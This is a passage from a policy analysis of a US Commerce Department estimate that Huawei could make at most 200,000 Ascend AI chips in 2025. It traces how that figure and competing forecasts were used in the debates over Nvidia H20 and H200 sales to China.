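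Huawei and SMIC could therefore have chosen to increase Ascend's share, and the share may have risen after Kessler testified. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. John Moolenaar cited the report in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. An official forecast based on SMIC's practices in early 2025 would have missed such a change.

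Officials might also have assumed worse yields than SemiAnalysis did. SemiAnalysis called its yield assumptions conservative, and Bloomberg's sources described Chinese yields as "underwhelming" (Gulf News). But yield alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Yields would have to be about a sixth of what SemiAnalysis assumed to cut SMIC's output from 2.5 million dies to the roughly 400,000 needed for 200,000 910Cs. By comparison, the yields reported by the *Financial Times* doubled over a year. Officials would have had to assume both a lower yield and a much smaller allocation of wafers.

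The estimate may have been out of date. An official who trusted the *Financial Times*' figure of 200,000 accelerators for 2024, and expected little growth, would have reached Kessler's ceiling. The improvement in output that Bloomberg's sources described also came after the hearing. But Kessler was forecasting the full year, and the *Financial Times* had already reported in February that Huawei planned to double its production in 2025, so officials who relied on the newspaper for the 2024 figure would have had to disbelieve that later projection.

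Another possibility is that the department was cautious and counted only production it could confirm, which might leave out the TSMC dies if officials were unsure how many Huawei still had. But an official worried about underestimating a rival would usually choose a high ceiling, and Kessler warned Congress against a false sense of security.

### The most likely meaning

Neither BIS nor any former official appears to have explained the number publicly since the hearing. A later government estimate is an indirect clue to what it counted. In his December letter, Moolenaar cited a Bloomberg report that the government had considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China. Those estimates put capacity for the 910C at "a few million" in 2026 (House Select Committee on China). Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks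 of HBM, more than China's stockpile of 13 million, much of which Huawei had already used. The estimate makes more sense as a count of the logic dies Chinese factories could make, expressed as a number of 910Cs.

If the Commerce Department used "production capacity" in the same way in June, its 200,000 also referred to SMIC's dies. The comparison is only suggestive, because Bloomberg's report focused on White House officials, who may have used different estimates. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the H200 decision.

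The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 most likely covered only finished Ascend accelerators with logic dies from SMIC, wherever their memory came from. This fits Kessler's reference to capacity, his remark about deliveries and the small share of SMIC's wafers that went to Ascend. It is also consistent with total shipments of around 800,000. The main evidence against it is Kessler's sentence, which refers to Ascend chips in general and mentions neither SMIC nor Chinese-made dies. The next most likely explanation is that the department meant all Ascend accelerators and was wrong by a factor of about four.

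## How the figure was used in the dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

In Washington, opponents of chip sales to China think Chinese companies that cannot buy American AI chips mostly do without them, while supporters think those companies buy from Huawei. Both sides had reason to care about Kessler's estimate, because who is right depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make.

### The two arguments

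The case against selling runs roughly like this:

1. Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Chinese companies want.
2. Nvidia could supply many more, and its accelerators are at least as good for the work.
3. Chinese companies would therefore use Nvidia's accelerators on top of Huawei's, so sales would add greatly to China's computing power.
4. That computing power would help China's AI companies and armed forces compete with America's, so the United States should not sell.

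The case for selling starts from a different view of Huawei:

1. Huawei's accelerators, or systems that link many of them, are good enough to replace Nvidia's.
2. Huawei can make enough to supply the Chinese market, or soon will.
3. A ban therefore costs China little computing power and hands Nvidia's customers to Huawei.
4. Those customers bring Huawei money and software developers. Sales would keep the developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so the United States should sell.

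The estimate of at most 200,000 chips is relevant only to the claims about Huawei's output. It doesn't cover how good the AI chips are, their military value, or whether Beijing lets companies buy American ones.

The claims about Huawei's output matter because of the gap between what it makes and what China wants. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei would have supplied about 5 percent of them at 200,000 and 20 percent at IDC's own figure of 812,000. It could not have replaced Nvidia that year at either level, but at the higher one it was already a substantial supplier.

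### The H20 in the summer of 2025

The first sales dispute after Kessler's testimony concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits in the 2023 export rules. Lennart Heim, the RAND researcher who had estimated Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, described the chip in ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD*. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, more than the H100 can. The rules did not limit memory bandwidth, which matters most when companies run finished models.

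The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. John Moolenaar objected to the reversal in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He argued that a ban was unlikely to "simply shift demand to domestic Chinese alternatives" because Chinese companies could not match the scale at which Nvidia could make H20s. As evidence, he cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. He compared this with the 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to deploy that year, and noted that xAI's Colossus data centre alone already held more than 200,000.

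The comparison with American deployment doesn't depend much on the exact Huawei figure, since 14 million is 70 times 200,000 and still more than 17 times 800,000. Moolenaar's central claim depends more on that figure. He wanted the department to compare the H20 with what was "domestically available at a relevant scale", and outside estimates of the scale of Huawei's supply differed from the department's.

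In August, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. He called the chip "obsolete" and said that Huawei had a similar one. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, cited the 200,000 figure, which he credited to Lutnick, while discussing that defence on ChinaTalk. Heim replied that the "quantity argument is way more important" than the one about quality. If Nvidia sold a million H20s, as some had projected, China would get five times as many chips as Huawei could make. He said that selling a few thousand, or even 200,000, would be very different.

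Heim gave a wider range in another interview that month. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025), Nvidia was trying to ship 700,000 to 1 million H20s to China that year. That is 3.5 to 5 times Huawei's output if Huawei made 200,000 accelerators, but 0.9 to 1.25 times if it made 800,000.

These figures are numbers of chips, but the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed, so the table below also compares the two companies' chips on both measures. It assumes that Huawei made only 910Cs. For each 910C, it uses Heim's figure of 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and Epoch AI's estimate of a little over three-quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed.

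| 700,000 to 1 million H20s, as a multiple of Huawei's output | If Huawei made 200,000 | If Huawei made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 3.5 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.4 to 6.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Arithmetic speed | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |

The higher Huawei figure weakens Heim's argument but does not overturn it. H20 sales would still have added at least as much capacity for running models as Huawei's whole output for the year. They would have added about a fifth as much capacity as Huawei's output for training new models, which relies more on arithmetic speed.

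Heim's reliance on the 200,000 figure is odd, because he estimated that Huawei had obtained nearly 3 million dies from TSMC, enough to finish many more accelerators. He mentioned those dies in the interview that TBPN Digest summarised, as evidence that China struggled to make its own. In late 2025, the research firm Rhodium Group offered a way to reconcile the two estimates. It attributed the 200,000 to "internal US government sources" and wrote that others reached 700,000 or more by including the dies from TSMC.

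If Rhodium's explanation is right, Moolenaar and Heim compared H20 sales with only part of Huawei's supply. Chinese buyers in 2025 could use an accelerator regardless of where its logic dies were made, so total shipments were the better comparison for that year. China's own production matters more once the TSMC dies run out.

Heim also argued against selling on grounds that didn't depend on Huawei's output. He said on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies were already buying Ascends in case they were cut off again, and that SMIC would keep improving its manufacturing for phones. Moving from CUDA to Huawei's software would be painful, but companies would have to do it only once. He conceded that Huawei's software would be worse if fewer people used it. According to TBPN Digest, he thought even 200,000 Ascends might be enough to get a community of developers started. A supporter of sales could therefore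 accept Kessler's low number and still worry that restricting sales would give Huawei customers.

### "A few million" 910Cs and the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that Trump had concluded the sale carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. The article cited one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations.

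The blog Climateer Investing (2025) reproduces more of Bloomberg's article. Officials had considered everything from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. They settled on selling the H200 while keeping newer chips for American customers, which they thought would preserve an 18-month lead. The source said the conclusion that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 had added urgency. Bloomberg contrasted this with the June estimate of 200,000 Ascends.

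The two numbers cover different years, so the second isn't strictly a correction of the first. But even 2 million 910Cs would be ten times Kessler's ceiling for the whole Ascend line. It would also be far more than the roughly 600,000 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*.

The case for selling depended on a high estimate of Huawei's output, because Huawei has to use more chips to match an Nvidia system. Officials had focused on the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 910Cs, and found that it performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 accelerators. Huawei could build about 520 of these systems from 200,000 910Cs, or 5,200 from 2 million. The systems would add little to China's total computing power unless Huawei could make the accelerators in bulk.

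Moolenaar made much the same point in his reply of 12 December, also published by the House Select Committee on the CCP. He wrote that the CloudMatrix outperformed Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips, and that the decisive measure was total computing power. He also argued that Huawei would have to make the 910C with Chinese parts now that it could no longer get parts from TSMC, and that it was "far from clear" it could do so "at scale, or even at all". Moolenaar did not repeat the 200,000 figure, although it would have been an obvious reply to "a few million".

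### What Nvidia told the government

Nvidia gave the government a document estimating Huawei's output while lobbying to sell chips to China in 2025. The Wire China, which reviewed the document, reported in 2026 that Nvidia estimated Huawei's sales at 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and 1 million in 2025. Nvidia projected that by the end of 2026, SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs and would be making 50,000 a month. It also projected that SMIC would be producing several million of the less powerful 910B by 2027.

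Nvidia used these numbers to argue that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growth gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. This was the strongest form of the argument for selling, since it implied that Huawei could supply the world as well as China.

The document contained no new modelling of Huawei's production. Nvidia had drawn on outside researchers, including CSIS and SemiAnalysis, and on Wall Street firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. Nvidia's figure of 1 million is therefore not independent support for the higher estimates of 2025 output, and it exceeds all of the main ones.

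Nvidia's forecast for the 910C was also much lower than the one officials reportedly accepted. At 50,000 a month, SMIC would make 600,000 a year, which matches Huawei's reported plan but is far below "a few million". Officials may have had other evidence, or they may have combined figures for different models or years, since Nvidia did expect millions of 910Bs by 2027. It isn't clear from Bloomberg's account which explanation is correct.

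Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report on Huawei's die stock, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers, and that having many chips did not make Huawei competitive. Heim thought Nvidia had weakened its own case by citing the TSMC dies. He argued that Huawei would have had no reason to turn to TSMC if it could have had that many dies made in China. An Nvidia spokesperson declined to comment on the document but said that Chinese AI models already ran well on Chinese hardware.

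### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations published Chris McGuire's reply to the H200 decision. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's computing power by multiplying each company's output by the rated processing speed of its chips. He assumed 4.5 million accelerators for Nvidia in 2025, and 400,000 910Cs for Huawei in a middle case or 800,000 in an aggressive one. Even the aggressive case gave Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power, so his argument did not depend on the official estimate being right. At the official maximum of 200,000 chips, the same method gives a little over 1 percent.

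McGuire wrongly described 800,000 as "double the highest public estimates". SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 three months earlier, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported more than 800,000 in April. The mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, because his extreme case was close to what Huawei seems to have shipped, and he probably overstated its computing power by treating every accelerator as a 910C.

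He extended the aggressive case to 2 million accelerators in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power still fell relative to Nvidia's, to 4 percent and then 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster.

Later forecasts for 2026 were similar. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch's range. Half of Huawei's accelerators would be the new 950PR, and 430,000 would be 910Cs. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a shorter version of Epoch's analysis, puts the gap in total computing power at roughly 25 times.

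David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate Banking Committee a lower estimate on 11 June 2026. Feith (2026) cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, and the United States 6.89 million. Huawei's output would then be about 1 to 2 percent of the American total. This estimate compares Huawei with all American production, whereas Epoch and McGuire compared it with Nvidia alone.

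| Source | Forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 | Share of American computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware | 600,000 910Cs | Not given |
| US officials, in Climateer Investing | "A few million" 910Cs | Not given |
| McGuire's aggressive case | 2 million accelerators | About 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress, in Feith | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | About 1 to 2% of the US total |
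| Epoch AI | 1.5 million accelerators | Under 4% of Nvidia's |

These shares are good evidence against the claim that Huawei could satisfy world demand, but weaker evidence about the Chinese market, because Nvidia sells to the whole world. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would equal more than a third of all cards shipped in China in 2025, though most would be much less powerful than Nvidia's and Chinese demand has been growing.

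Whether H200 sales would transform China's position depends on how much Huawei can produce, as in the H20 comparison. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that order is about 2.3 times the computing power Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026. If Huawei could instead make 2 to 3 million 910Cs, the order would equal only about 0.9 to 1.3 times its output. H200 sales would therefore matter much less under the officials' assessment than under Epoch's forecast.

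Feith cited an analysis that estimated smuggled accelerators at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. That median is higher than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's entire 2025 output. Chinese companies facing a ban could buy smuggled Nvidia chips as well as Ascends, so a ban may hold back less computing power than its supporters hope and send fewer customers to Huawei than Nvidia warns.

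### Official statements in 2026

The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 that let it approve H200 exports case by case. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reported that China could receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers bought. The White House AI adviser David Sacks led the administration's argument that sales would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called this a "fantasy".

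Sacks himself had already expressed doubts in December, when he said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If Beijing keeps Nvidia out to protect Huawei, US approval of sales can neither win back customers nor add much to China's computing power, however many chips Huawei makes.

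Kessler returned to Congress on 14 July 2026 for another hearing on his bureau's budget. His prepared statement covered penalties, staffing and tariffs, and included no figure for Huawei's production. According to Legis1, a congressional news service, he said under questioning that very few H200s had been shipped, although the department had approved about $10 billion in licences. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, also reported his remark about "very few shipments".

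Bill Huizenga, whose question had elicited the 200,000 figure a year earlier, this time pressed Kessler about Chinese access to Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) reported that Kim asked about foreign chip factories and controls on manufacturing equipment. None of these accounts includes a new estimate of Huawei's output or a correction to the old one, though they don't cover every exchange. Neither Kessler nor Lutnick appears to have publicly revised the figure elsewhere in 2026.

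Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still argues that the world's AI should run on American technology, as he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The day before, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how much more computing power than China the United States would have by 2030 if it enforced strict controls and withdrew the H200 licences. It would have 17 times as much if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew quickly.

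Lutnick may soon have to answer questions about chip exports again. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December 2026, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).
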